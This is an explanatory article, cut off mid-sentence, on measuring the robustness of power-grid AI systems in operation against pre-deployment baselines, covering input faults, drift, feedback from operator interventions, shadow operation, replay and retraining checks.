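# Measuring the robustness of power-grid AI in operation against a pre-deployment baseline

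## AI in grid operation and how its performance can fall

Grid operators use or test artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast electricity demand and generation, flag overloads before they occur, and recommend switching actions that relieve them. A system that performed well in tests may perform worse in operation because its data, the grid, or the software around it has changed. To measure the decline, an operator compares current performance with a pre-deployment baseline, which is the performance recorded for a fixed version of the system on stated data before it entered operation.

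A dispatcher in a control room keeps power flows within their limits. Suppose two lines supply a region, and the northern one carries 105 per cent of its limit. An AI assistant recommends reconnecting a substation to move part of the flow to the southern line, and displays the predicted effect with a confidence value. But the meter on the southern line has failed and reads zero. That line already carries 95 per cent of its limit, so the action would only move the overload from one line to the other. The model works exactly as it did in testing, but one of its inputs is wrong.

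This hypothetical example draws on a congestion-management use case in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025). In that use case, a dispatcher checks the grid at five-minute resolution and receives a recommendation, then accepts it, asks for an explanation or runs simulations manually to find another action. The paper models random faults by setting a measurement to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average, without changing the real grid. Such a change to the data, accidental or deliberate, is called a perturbation.

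### The control room and its data

A transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, the Dutch TSO. Regular operators mostly coordinated maintenance and switching, while senior operators dealt with congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer carries, or is forecast to carry, more power than its limit.

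The limit on how much power a line can carry is often thermal, because current heats the conductor. If an overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects the line, its flow spreads over the rest of the grid, and other lines may overload in turn. Hamon, Elfving and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness indicators for power systems*, describe this as the route to cascading failure. The dispatcher can reroute power at little cost by changing the topology, meaning which lines connect to which busbar (the common conductor inside a substation). The dispatcher can also change the output of power stations, which is called redispatch, but this costs money and takes time to arrange. Operators sometimes temporarily give up redundancy in part of the grid.

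They must also plan for failures that have not happened. The N-1 criterion is the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 MW and each carry 60 MW. In normal operation their loading is 60 per cent. If one fails, the other must carry all 120 MW, so the N-1 loading of the pair is

(60 + 60) / 100 = 120 per cent.

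The pair breaks the rule even though nothing is overloaded at that moment. Koster reports that operators sometimes accept an N-1 loading of 100 to 120 per cent for a while, knowing that the wrong failure would then cause an overload. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) defines the figure for a whole grid as the highest N-1 loading over all monitored lines and transformers and all single outages. The paper uses the DC approximation, a simplified power-flow calculation that is fast because it leaves out voltage differences. A result below 100 per cent rules out thermal overloads within that approximation, but it does not cover voltages or dynamic stability, so a good score on this figure alone does not show that an AI keeps the grid secure.

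Advice must also arrive early enough for the dispatcher to act on it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the lead time of the action. If a line will trip in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 15 minutes to carry out, the dispatcher has five minutes to decide, and even correct advice that arrives after that is too late to prevent the trip.

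Operators monitor the grid remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects flows, voltages and switch positions from substations. State estimation then combines these readings with a model of the grid to compute the state that fits them best. Because the readings overlap, this calculation can expose a bad one. For example, a reading of zero on a line usually stands out when neighbouring lines show heavy flow, unless there are too few meters nearby to check it against. Small errors are harder to detect. Tjhay and colleagues limited their deliberate manipulations to 10 per cent of each value because earlier research had found that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size.

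An AI tool usually works from the output of these earlier steps. The Idaho National Laboratory's reference page *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes switching tools that take the results of state estimation and power-flow calculations as inputs and leave the decision to the operator. If state estimation misses an error, the AI receives it in data that appears to have been checked.

### Three tasks for AI

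**Forecasting** models predict quantities such as a region's load at noon tomorrow or the output of its solar parks. Their errors are easy to compute because the actual values are known once the forecast hour has passed.

**Security assessment** means judging whether the grid would survive a given failure. Simulation can do this, but slowly. In a case study on TenneT, LF Energy (2026), which hosts open-source energy software, notes that calculations for the European intraday security process took longer than the required time resolution allowed. A trained model can give a quick estimate, but its errors are hard to find because most of the failures it assesses never happen, and only a slower simulation can supply the correct answer.

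**Action recommendation** proposes what the dispatcher should do. Several actions may be acceptable, and once the dispatcher has acted, nobody can observe what the other actions would have caused.

Much of the research on recommendations uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number given at each step for the state of the grid. Designers choose the formula for the reward, which may favour low line loading, low cost or keeping the grid running. A high total means only that the agent did well by that formula. For instance, Peter and Korkali (2024) judged the agents in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* by how long they avoided grid failure.

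Nobody lets an untrained agent experiment on a real grid, so agents learn by trial and error in a simulator. The most common is Grid2Op, a Python package created by RTE, the French TSO. It gives the agent data on flows, line capacities, topology, generation and demand on synthetic test grids, and lets it simulate an action before taking it (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, *Managing power grids through topology actions*, 2023). *RL2Grid* (2025) builds a standard set of benchmark tasks on Grid2Op. Tjhay and colleagues also ran their tests in Grid2Op, using a 14-node grid and episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days of simulated operation. Real transmission grids are far larger and have messier data.

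### Why performance falls

In the opening example, performance falls because of faulty or manipulated inputs. Neither the grid nor the model has changed, but the data passing between them are wrong. Performance can drop suddenly and recover as soon as someone repairs the meter. An attacker can cause the same drop deliberately, and would choose the values that do the most damage.

Drift is a slower, lasting change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, after the model was trained. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks, so that operators face new flow patterns dominated by generation. TenneT's engineers report this as a burden on operators and do not claim that it has damaged a model. However, a forecasting model trained before the solar parks were built would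 likely have learned that the region draws power at noon on a sunny day, when it may now export power. The forecast would then be wrong even with accurate meter readings. Repairing the input data would not help, and the model would need new training data.

Some changes to the grid or its software are deliberate and happen on a known date. A new line alters the flows around it, even with the same generation and load. A software change can also alter the data the AI receives. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, describes ReFlow, a platform that takes network models and operational forecasts in a standard exchange format and runs security calculations in parallel. Suppose an operator moves to a platform of this kind and the new export reverses the sign convention for power flow on some lines. An AI trained on the old files would read imports as exports on those lines. This fault is invented,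 and no source reports it in ReFlow. Unlike with drift, the operator knows when the change will happen and can test the AI on the new configuration beforehand.

The boundaries are not sharp. One new solar park is a change to the grid with a known date, but fifty added over three years amount to drift. The cause of a single bad day is not obvious either. During Koster's observation, an overload appeared that no forecast had shown. The senior operator isolated a section of the grid, a quick fix that temporarily put the system at higher risk. The operator then had to compare forecasts with live values by hand across several systems to find out what had gone wrong. Forecasts in that control room ran only every one to three hours, so some of the mismatch may have come from outdated forecasts rather than a fault in the forecasting model.

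### Accuracy, robustness, resilience and reliability

People often use "accuracy", "reliability", "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, and the European Union's AI Act gives some of these terms legal weight. Tjhay and colleagues define robustness and resilience for grid agents. Accuracy and reliability can keep their ordinary engineering meanings.

- Accuracy is the closeness of the system's outputs to the correct ones, on stated data.
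- Robustness is the ability of the AI system to keep its performance when its inputs or conditions are disturbed.
- Resilience is the ability of the AI system to recover after its performance has fallen. Tjhay and colleagues also include preparing for disturbances and adapting to them, but their indicators mainly measure the fall and the recovery.
- Reliability is the ability to meet a stated requirement over a stated period of real service.

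Two hypothetical load forecasters show how much robustness and accuracy can differ. The load in their region varies between 900 and 1,100 MW and averages 1,000 MW. Forecaster A has a mean error of 10 MW when its temperature feed works and 300 MW when the feed fails, which happens in 2 per cent of hours. Forecaster B always predicts 700 MW, so its mean error is 300 MW whether or not the feed works.

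A is accurate but fragile. Its mean error over all hours is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 300 = 15.8 MW, which looks respectable but hides the 300 MW error in the hours when the feed fails. B is useless, but its error does not rise at all when the feed fails, while A's rises by 290 MW. An indicator that records only the change under disturbance would therefore rate B as more robust. Likewise, an agent that always recommends doing nothing will never change its recommendation, however badly someone corrupts its data. A robustness figure means little unless the undisturbed performance is reported with it.

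A and B also differ in resilience. A may recover as soon as the feed returns, or hours later if it also uses its own recent outputs as inputs. B's performance never falls, so recovery time does not apply to it. For reliability, suppose the operator requires an error below 50 MW. If A's error stays below that limit whenever its feed works, A meets the requirement in 98 per cent of hours and B in none. A's 98 per cent depends as much on how often the feed fails as on the model, so the same model would be less reliable in a region with worse telemetry.

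### A strong grid can hide a failing model

Grid engineers used terms such as robustness and reliability in their own ways long before AI arrived. Hamon and colleagues found no agreed definition of robustness for power systems. Grid reliability does have an established meaning, which covers adequacy (enough generation and capacity), security (withstanding failures), power quality and, more recently, resilience. All of these are properties of the grid itself. A grid may be resilient because crews restore lines quickly, so an operator can't use that resilience to judge its forecasting model.

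Hamon and colleagues treat an outcome such as the grid's frequency as the result of prior conditions, unplanned events and the measures operators take. An AI's advice affects the outcome only through those measures, so the outcome is weak evidence about the AI's performance. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, suppose each carries 30 MW, which makes the N-1 loading 60 per cent. A recommendation that wrongly adds 10 MW to each line does no harm, because the loading rises only to 80 per cent. If each line already carries 45 MW, the same mistake raises the N-1 loading from 90 to 110 per cent. A mild winter can therefore hide a model's deterioration for months, while a storm can black out a region even when every recommendation was right.

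Operators' normal work also hides AI failures. A dispatcher who rejects a bad recommendation protects the grid, but the error leaves no trace unless someone records the rejection.

Simulations by Tjhay and colleagues show an example of this masking. Under random measurement faults, total reward and grid survival time stayed above 90 per cent of their undisturbed levels in most settings. The reward per action was much lower because the agent took more actions to reach about the same result, which an operator would not have seen by checking only whether the power stayed on.

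### Which systems are in live use

AI for grid operation has moved past pure research, but unevenly. CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* selected five use cases for their maturity and the sector's interest, including renewable-energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment and congestion management. Operators' own documents are better evidence of what runs today, because the survey is more than three years old and covered uses under consideration as well as actual ones.

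The most automated example is the "Optimizer" used by Swissgrid, Switzerland's national TSO, to buy control energy, which is power it can call up at short notice to keep production and consumption in balance. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that Swissgrid brought the tool into live operation between January and May 2025. It forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval, while operators regularly check the results. It began as decision support, which staff hardly used at first. According to Swissgrid's *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026), activation is automatic only up to a certain threshold. Steiner's article is good evidence that the system is live, but he is a communication manager at the company and gives no error rates, so the article is poor evidence of how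 well the system performs.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call TenneT's GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO's control room. Several of them work for TSOs, including TenneT, and Koster also describes the tool as deployed. Whether it counts as AI depends on the definition. According to Viebahn and colleagues, the first version covers nine substations and the day ahead. It computes the power flows for every relevant topology, filters out those that cause overloads, and finds good sequences of topologies with a shortest-path algorithm. Groeneveld and colleagues (2026), two of whom are at TenneT, describe it as dynamic programming combined with rules from the field. Neither account includes a trained model, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only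 as a possible way to speed up later versions. LF Energy lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion, but that label does not fit GridOptions as its developers describe it.

A tool with no trained model cannot drift in the strict sense, but it can still go out of date. In its first deployment, GridOptions offered operators a fixed shortlist of switching strategies, which TenneT derived from historical days and planned to revise perhaps once a month. The tool recalculated the flows for each new day, but a shortlist based on last year's flow patterns may contain nothing suited to this summer's. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are calculated from forecasts, and the developers call day-ahead data "usually flawed" and list a later check against real-time snapshots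 as future work.

NESO, the system operator of Great Britain, found topology-optimisation tools partly developed and operational at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* project ended with a plan for building a control-room tool, and *The Volta programme* describes NESO's work on AI for dispatch as an innovation programme.

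Reinforcement-learning agents that advise on switching are further from routine use. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, an open-source project to which RTE and TenneT contribute, develops such agents and is at the sandbox stage. Its developers train and validate them in the Grid2Op simulator. The most detailed robustness figures for grid AI therefore describe agents in a simulator, whereas the tools that Swissgrid and TenneT have put into their control rooms forecast, select offers and search through topologies. An operator can use the indicators from that research but will have to measure the values on its own system.

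## What performance should be compared with

If a load forecaster has a mean error of 4 MW this month, the model may have become worse, or the month may have been harder to forecast. The operator can tell which only by comparing the error with a baseline. Four baselines are available, and each suits a different question.

- The frozen pre-deployment score stays fixed once the system enters operation. Has the measured figure changed since then?
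- The undisturbed half of a paired run is the simulated result of the same version, in the same situation, with clean inputs. How much performance does a particular disturbance cost?
- A reference method, such as repeating last week's load, gets a score on the same live cases as the AI. Is the AI still better than a simple alternative?
- The score expected under current conditions is what the system would achieve today if it still made its old errors in each kind of condition. Has the model become worse, or has the job become harder?

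### The score from before deployment

The frozen score is easy to keep, but it can make a live system look worse than it is, because a test on past data may use information that nobody had at the time. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes forecasts nominally made at 11:30 that draw on weather forecasts published hours later. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) cites price-forecasting studies that used wind and solar forecasts from ENTSO-E, the European association of TSOs. ENTSO-E releases these after 18:00, six hours after the day-ahead market closes. A model tested this way will probably lose accuracy on its first live day without having deteriorated. To avoid this, the operator should compute the frozen score using only the inputs available when each forecast was due.

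Test data also become outdated. Kleinebrahm and colleagues point out that the best method on data from 2011 to 2018 may no longer be competitive, because renewable generation, bidding behaviour and regulation keep changing. If the error in operation is higher than the error measured before deployment, the region may have become harder to forecast. The higher error is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model, but the operator still needs to know about it because its reserves have to cover the actual error.

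### The undisturbed half of a paired run

In a paired run, the same version of the AI goes through one simulated situation twice, with disturbed inputs the second time, so any gap between the two results comes from the disturbance and the AI's response to it. Tjhay and colleagues test their agents this way.

Comparing a model's error under a disturbance with its current error on clean inputs cannot reveal ageing, because both errors come from the same aged model. For example, a forecasting model might have an error of 2.8 MW with clean inputs and 3.8 MW with a faulty meter, and a year later have errors of 3.8 MW and 4.8 MW. The fault still adds 1 MW, so robustness by this measure is unchanged, although the model's error with clean inputs is now as large as its error with the fault was a year earlier.

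Live operation provides no undisturbed run for comparison, because nobody knows the correct reading while a meter is broken. An operator that stores its raw inputs can create one afterwards by inserting the corrected readings and rerunning the same version of the system. A rerun forecast can be compared directly with the actual load, but a rerun switching recommendation only shows whether the advice would have been different.

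### A simple alternative on the same days

According to OpenSTEF's *Intro to Energy Forecasting*, the guide to an open-source forecasting package, last Monday's load is the best predictor of this Monday's. Repeating last week's load requires no training and almost no computation, which makes it a good reference method.

In EnergyBench, a public benchmark that began in October 2026, models forecast the next day's prices, load, and wind and solar generation in up to six European market zones each day at 11:30. Genov and colleagues divide each model's total error by the total error from using last week's values as the forecast for the same days. A result of 0.5 means the model had half the error of repeating last week's values, and a result above 1 means it had a larger error.

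The comparison divides the model's total error by the reference's total error, because an average of daily ratios can mislead. If a model has an error of 20 MW on each of two days, and the reference has 5 MW on one and 100 MW on the other, the daily ratios are 4.0 and 0.2. Their average is 2.1, which makes the model look about twice as bad as the reference. The ratio of the totals is 40 / 105 = 0.38, which describes the two days together more fairly.

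Comparison with the reference can reveal a failure that an overall score hides. In the first 32 live days, a decision-tree model trained on four weeks of data had a relative error of 0.34 across all the quantities it forecast. On load alone, its relative error was 1.03, slightly worse than repeating last week's values. Genov and colleagues attribute this to the training period, which was too short for the model to learn how load responds to weather.

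However, a weak reference makes the AI look better than it is. Last week's wind predicts tomorrow's poorly, so almost any model that uses a weather forecast will beat a reference based on it. On wind, the error of Google's TimesFM 3.0 was only 0.17 times the reference's, but the grid operators' own forecasts achieved 0.14 on the same cases. The operator's existing forecast is therefore a useful second reference. *Improving Close-to-Real-Time Grid Security Assessment Through Measurement-Based Forecast Calibration*, by Kidane, De Schutter and Lehner, uses an intraday congestion forecast at TransnetBW, a German TSO, and corrects its bias first. Without that step, a new method could look better just for removing an offset that simple subtraction would also remove.

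Scoring the same days also does not remove every difference in difficulty. One unchanged model in EnergyBench had a relative error of 0.51 over eighteen days and 0.44 over the last nine of them. An operator comparing those two figures might wrongly report that the model had improved.

An agent that recommends switching actions is usually compared with doing nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) makes this comparison in a simulator, excluding the 118 of 364 simulated days that had no congestion. An agent that solved 80 per cent of the remaining 246 days would score about 87 per cent if the days without congestion counted as successes. A live success rate can therefore rise simply because the season has less congestion, unless the operator applies the same rule for selecting days before and after deployment.

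### Allowing for operating conditions

Consider a hypothetical forecaster with a mean error of 2 MW in calm hours and 6 MW in windy hours. Calm hours made up 80 per cent of its test data, so its frozen score is

0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 6 = 2.8 MW.

In a stormy month only half the hours are calm, and the mean error becomes

0.50 × 2 + 0.50 × 6 = 4.0 MW.

This is 43 per cent higher, yet the model is no worse in either kind of hour.

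The reverse is more dangerous because nobody investigates it. Let the errors rise by 25 per cent in both conditions, to 2.5 and 7.5 MW, in a month when 95 per cent of hours are calm:

0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 7.5 = 2.75 MW.

The live figure is slightly better than the test score, and the loss is invisible.

To separate the two effects, let p be a condition's share of the baseline data and q its share of the live data. Let a be the baseline error in that condition and b the live error. Summing over the conditions gives

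frozen score = Σ p × a

live score = Σ q × b.

The two scores differ in both their shares and their errors. Putting the baseline shares into the live score leaves only the errors free to differ:

adjusted live score = Σ p × b.

For the calm month this is 0.80 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 7.5 = 3.5 MW. The 25 per cent increase over 2.8 MW exactly matches the actual loss. For the stormy month it is 2.8 MW, which correctly indicates no loss.

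The score expected under current conditions uses the opposite substitution. It combines the live shares with the baseline errors, Σ q × a, which for the calm month is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2 MW. The observed 2.75 MW is again 25 per cent too high. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this quantity to split a change in performance into two parts:

live − frozen = (expected − frozen) + (live − expected)

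2.75 − 2.8 = (2.2 − 2.8) + (2.75 − 2.2) = −0.60 + 0.55 = −0.05 MW.

Calmer weather took 0.60 MW off the error, and the worse model put 0.55 MW back.

Both methods give 25 per cent here because the errors rose by the same proportion everywhere. If only the windy-hour error had risen, from 6 to 9 MW, the adjusted score would be 3.4 MW, or 21 per cent above the frozen score. The live score would be 2.35 MW, only 7 per cent above the expected 2.2 MW. In that case, the fault would have raised the average error by 7 per cent during the calm spell, and would raise it by 21 per cent if the weather returned to the test mix. An operator deciding whether to keep the model through the winter should use the larger figure. That figure is less certain, however, because the adjustment gives a fifth of the total weight to windy hours. A calm month of 720 hours contains only 36 of them, and a single storm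 could supply most of those.

Neither method can handle conditions absent from the baseline. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind speeds above any in the training data. Wind farms might then produce a great deal of power or shut down for safety, and the model has no basis for predicting which. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares errors on a distribution that the old and new data share. The operator has no baseline outside that overlap, so it should report results for those hours separately.

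Kok and colleagues suggest splitting results by type of grid node, season, weather, weekday and time of day. The operator should choose these conditions before it sees the live results, because with enough categories it could attribute almost any loss in performance to changed conditions. For instance, a category for hours with heavy solar generation could hide the drift that new solar parks cause. If the model was always poor in such hours and the only change is that they have become common, the adjusted score shows no decline, even though the forecasts are less useful and new training data might help.

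### When a correct warning looks false

The operator's own actions also change the data, because operators use congestion forecasts to prevent congestion. *Net congestion forecasting* (van Es, 2024) explains that grid operators need load forecasts because they must ask generators a day ahead to curtail (reduce) their output. Van Es works at Alliander, a Dutch distribution system operator, which runs grids at lower voltages than a TSO.

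Suppose a substation in a solar region can export 40 MW. The model forecasts 46 MW for noon tomorrow, the operator asks the solar parks to cut 8 MW, and at noon the meter reads 38 MW. A program that compares the forecast with the meter reading will record an error of 8 MW and a false alarm, even though the forecast prevented an overload and may have been perfect.

Retraining on these readings makes the problem worse. Kok and colleagues, who work at the Dutch metrology institute VSL, TU Delft and Alliander, warn that loads above the limit may vanish from the training data. Depending on its type, the model may then predict no overloads until they start to happen and possibly damage equipment. In the example, the model would learn that a sunny noon brings 38 MW and would forecast that load the next time. The operator would do nothing, and the substation would carry 46 MW, or 115 per cent of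 its limit. Kok and colleagues infer this risk from the way such models learn and report no case of it happening. Their argument still seems hard to dispute for a model that learns from uncorrected readings. The model they describe trains on three months of data, and operators could easily have prevented every overload in that time.

The new, damaged version would even get better raw scores than the old one. While the old version still issues the warnings and the operator still curtails, the meter keeps reading 38 MW. The new version forecasts 38 MW and appears to have no error, while the old one appears to be wrong by 8 MW. An operator choosing by raw score would therefore install the new version, even though it cannot issue the warnings.

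Researchers call this general problem performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as a prediction that influences its own outcome and so changes the data that later versions of the model receive. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If doctors give extra care to the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and the measured share of correct warnings comes out too low, while the share of correct all-clears comes out too high. A grid forecaster's raw score likewise understates how accurate its warnings are when operators act on them, and overstates how accurate its all-clears are.

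### Recovering the load without the intervention

The operator must first define what the model should predict. The right answer was 46 MW if the target is the load without curtailment, and 38 MW if it is the load given a planned cut of 8 MW. The operator can check the second figure against the meter. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), this second approach works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded action. That condition fails if the operator publishes its forecast and factories shift their demand in response.

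Leaving out every hour in which the operator intervened biases the comparison, because those are mostly the hours with high forecasts, for which the operator bought the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found the same bias among untreated patients, who mostly had a low predicted risk. They show that scoring only the untreated can still reveal a change if one compares cases with similar predictions and one of two conditions holds. Either the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or any remaining bias stays constant over time. For a grid, the second condition fails if dispatchers come to trust the tool and act on warnings that they used to ignore, and once they act on every warning, there are none left to score.

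The alternative is to estimate the unmitigated load. Kok and colleagues require this for training data, and the same estimate can be used for scoring. In the example, the operator adds the estimated cut of 8 MW to the meter reading of 38 MW to get 46 MW. If the estimate of the cut may be wrong by 3 MW, the true unmitigated load lies between 43 and 49 MW. The forecast error could then be anything from 0 to 3 MW, so no analysis of that hour can show that performance has deteriorated by 2 MW.

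Studies of wind and solar power suggest how large this uncertainty can be. *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (2026) estimates German curtailment as potential generation minus actual generation, after allowing for cuts ordered by grid operators. Any error in the estimated potential therefore counts as curtailment. Actual generation is also partly an estimate, because transmission system operators extrapolate it from a sample of plants.

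Records of interventions may also be incomplete. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) filters curtailed periods out of its data on Belgian offshore wind, but has no record of the cuts that the farms' commercial managers ordered. Instead, it groups the data by wind speed and drops the lowest 5 per cent of outputs in each group. Moving the cut-off from the 1st percentile to the 10th would have raised the share of all data removed from about 0.5 per cent to about 7 per cent, and some of the discarded hours may have had low output for other reasons. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) had estimated curtailment volumes for British wind farms, but no record of each farm's available capacity, which also had to be estimated.

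The estimate must also be independent of the model under test. If an operator fills the gap with the model's own forecast, the measured error is always zero, and retraining on that data trains the model to reproduce its own forecasts. For a curtailed solar park, the output of similar uncurtailed parks nearby would be a better source. The method has to run automatically because Alliander, according to LF Energy, uses OpenSTEF to forecast congestion at thousands of grid locations.

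### Shadow operation and replay

Shadow operation means running the AI on live data and recording its outputs without acting on them, so the new model cannot influence the load it forecasts. EnergyBench is close to a public example, since it locks each forecast before the market closes, rejects late ones and scores the rest against what happened. These rules prevent hindsight and late changes to the forecasts.

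Shadow operation prevents only the new model from influencing the grid. Operators still act on their existing tools, so the readings still contain interventions, and the 38 MW trap remains. The operator has to combine shadow operation with an estimate of the unmitigated load, or with a target that takes the recorded action into account. A short trial can also miss seasonal peaks. Genov and colleagues call their rankings provisional because 32 days in autumn include neither summer solar peaks nor winter demand peaks. A shadow trial also does not show how dispatchers would respond to the model's advice.

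Randomised trials would remove the selection bias, and Feng and colleagues (2023) consider them for patients. But a grid operator can hardly ignore a random half of its overload warnings to find out which were correct.

For switching recommendations, a shadow record contains the AI's advice and the result of whatever the dispatcher did instead, but not what the AI's action would have done. Replay estimates this by running the recorded situation through a simulator with the AI's action. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) measures the effect of a redispatch as the highest line loading after the action minus the highest loading after no action. The paper notes that many redispatch actions change the loading only slightly, and it treats differences within a tolerance band as ties. An operator should do the same. If the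 highest loading in replay is 96 per cent with the action and 97 per cent without it, and the simulator may be wrong by 2 percentage points, replay has not shown that the action helps.

The operator can measure the simulator's error by first replaying what the dispatcher did. If the simulator predicts 91 per cent on a line that reached 94, it is 3 points too low there. Some of this error will cancel when the operator compares two simulated actions, because both runs use the same flawed grid model. A different first action would also have changed the dispatcher's later decisions, so the error tends to grow as the replay gets longer, which makes short replays the most credible.

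*A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility* (Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes EnerTEF, a European test facility for energy AI that uses digital twins (simulations kept in step with real equipment). Each signal in a twin has an acceptable error, and the facility switches to a fallback when the twin exceeds that limit. For replay, a sensible equivalent would be to discard any case in which the simulator cannot reproduce the recorded state.

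### What to record with a baseline

A score is useful as a baseline only if someone can compute it again. The operator should therefore store the score with the exact model version and its settings, the data, the grid topology, and the code that calculates the metric.

The data must include the inputs as the model received them. OpenSTEF's guide notes that Saturday's weather forecast for Monday differs from Sunday's, so a file containing only the latest forecast cannot reproduce the model's original inputs. The guide also lists changes outside the model that can affect its accuracy, including a weather provider's new model, a wrongly configured meter and a new connection. Kok and colleagues point out that even correcting a bias in the measurements may make a model perform worse if it was trained on the biased ones. If the operator keeps a dated log of such changes, they can check it for a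 possible cause when the error jumps.

The actual values used to score forecasts need the same care. At a sunny midday, Dutch load is about 6 GW in ENTSO-E's series, which subtracts small-scale solar generation, and about 17 GW in the national series of total consumption. Switching from one to the other would add about 11 GW to the error of an unchanged model. When Genov and colleagues changed the definition of Dutch load, they stopped scoring forecasts made against the old one. They also store the first complete set of actual values, check it for revisions for three days, and score the day again if its energy changes by more than 0.5 per cent.

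Kok and colleagues require congestion-forecasting data to correspond to a fixed grid topology. If the operator moves a feeder from one substation to another, the load at both changes, so scores from before and after the move measure different quantities. For a switching agent, the record must also include line limits and the list of permitted actions, since a new line or a raised limit can make the same task easier.

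Metric code can fail as well. In EnergyBench, some Danish load forecasts ended at about 11:00 with a zero, and the program treated this as zero load for the rest of the day. Genov and colleagues discarded ten of these daily forecasts. Their benchmark leaves failed runs out of its comparisons, which is fair when comparing models that the benchmark itself runs. But in a control room, a missing forecast is a failure, so an operator should report the number of missing outputs alongside the error.

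### After retraining

The old model's score does not describe a retrained model. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a new model's performance on the original data can change unpredictably, even if the relation between inputs and correct outputs has stayed the same. Before switching models, the operator should score both versions on the original test data and on recent cases that neither version used in training. A drop in performance on the original data may be acceptable if those conditions are permanently gone, but it is a serious warning if they recur, for example every winter.

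Retraining can help. In the 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues tested a risk calculator for nausea after surgery on hospital records. Their monitoring method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for the version that was not retrained, while the predicted risks from a continually retrained version stayed in line with the observed ones. Feng and colleagues also advise using separate data for retraining and monitoring.

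The danger lies in replacing the baseline each time. Imagine that an operator retrains every quarter, accepts any new version whose error is no more than 5 per cent above the last one's, and then makes the new error the baseline. If each version is 4 per cent worse than the one before, all of them pass. After eight rounds the error has gone from 2.8 MW to

2.8 × 1.04⁸ = 3.8 MW,

a rise of 37 per cent in two years without a single failed check. The operator should keep the original baseline permanently and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous version.

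A reference method gives only a partial check over such a long period, because it may also get worse. If new solar parks make last week's load a poorer predictor of this week's, the reference's error might rise from 7.0 to 10.5 MW over the same two years. The AI's relative error would then fall from 0.40 to 0.36, even though its actual error grew by about 1 MW.

If the original version can still read the current data, the operator can run it in shadow mode alongside the newest version to find out why performance has declined. If the original version now has an error of 5 MW and the newest has 3.8 MW, the region has become harder to forecast and retraining has helped. If the original version still has an error of 2.8 MW, retraining has caused the decline, and the operator can go back to the original version.

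## Indicators of robustness to disturbed inputs

A robustness test disturbs the data that an AI receives and measures how much its performance or its advice changes. Tjhay and colleagues defined a set of indicators for agents that relieve congestion and tested them on paired runs in Grid2Op, so all their figures come from simulation. Some of the indicators measure the effect on the grid, such as how long it keeps running. Others measure only whether the agent's decisions change. An operator needs both kinds, because an agent can change many decisions harmlessly or cause a blackout by changing one.

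### The experiment

The study is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for energy and mobility networks. The EU's public record of the project, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists the study as a paper for the IEEE PowerTech 2025 conference.

Tjhay and colleagues used an existing agent rather than training a new one. *Managing power grids through topology actions* describes this "curriculum agent", so called because it learns in stages. The agent ran on the IEEE 14-bus grid for 35 episodes of up to 28 simulated days each, or 980 days if the grid survived every episode.

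In a disturbed run, the agent chooses its action based on altered readings, but the simulator applies that action to the true grid, so a false reading can do harm only by changing the agent's action.

Much other research on grid agents uses "robustness" for a different test, in which the grid is damaged but the readings are correct. In the 2020 competition that *Managing power grids through topology actions* used as its benchmark, an opponent disconnected lines almost at random. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also disconnects lines, and each line returns to service automatically after a set time. An agent that copes well with a lost line may still fail when a meter reads zero, so an operator can't use a score from one test in place of the other.

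Tjhay and colleagues disturbed the inputs in three ways:

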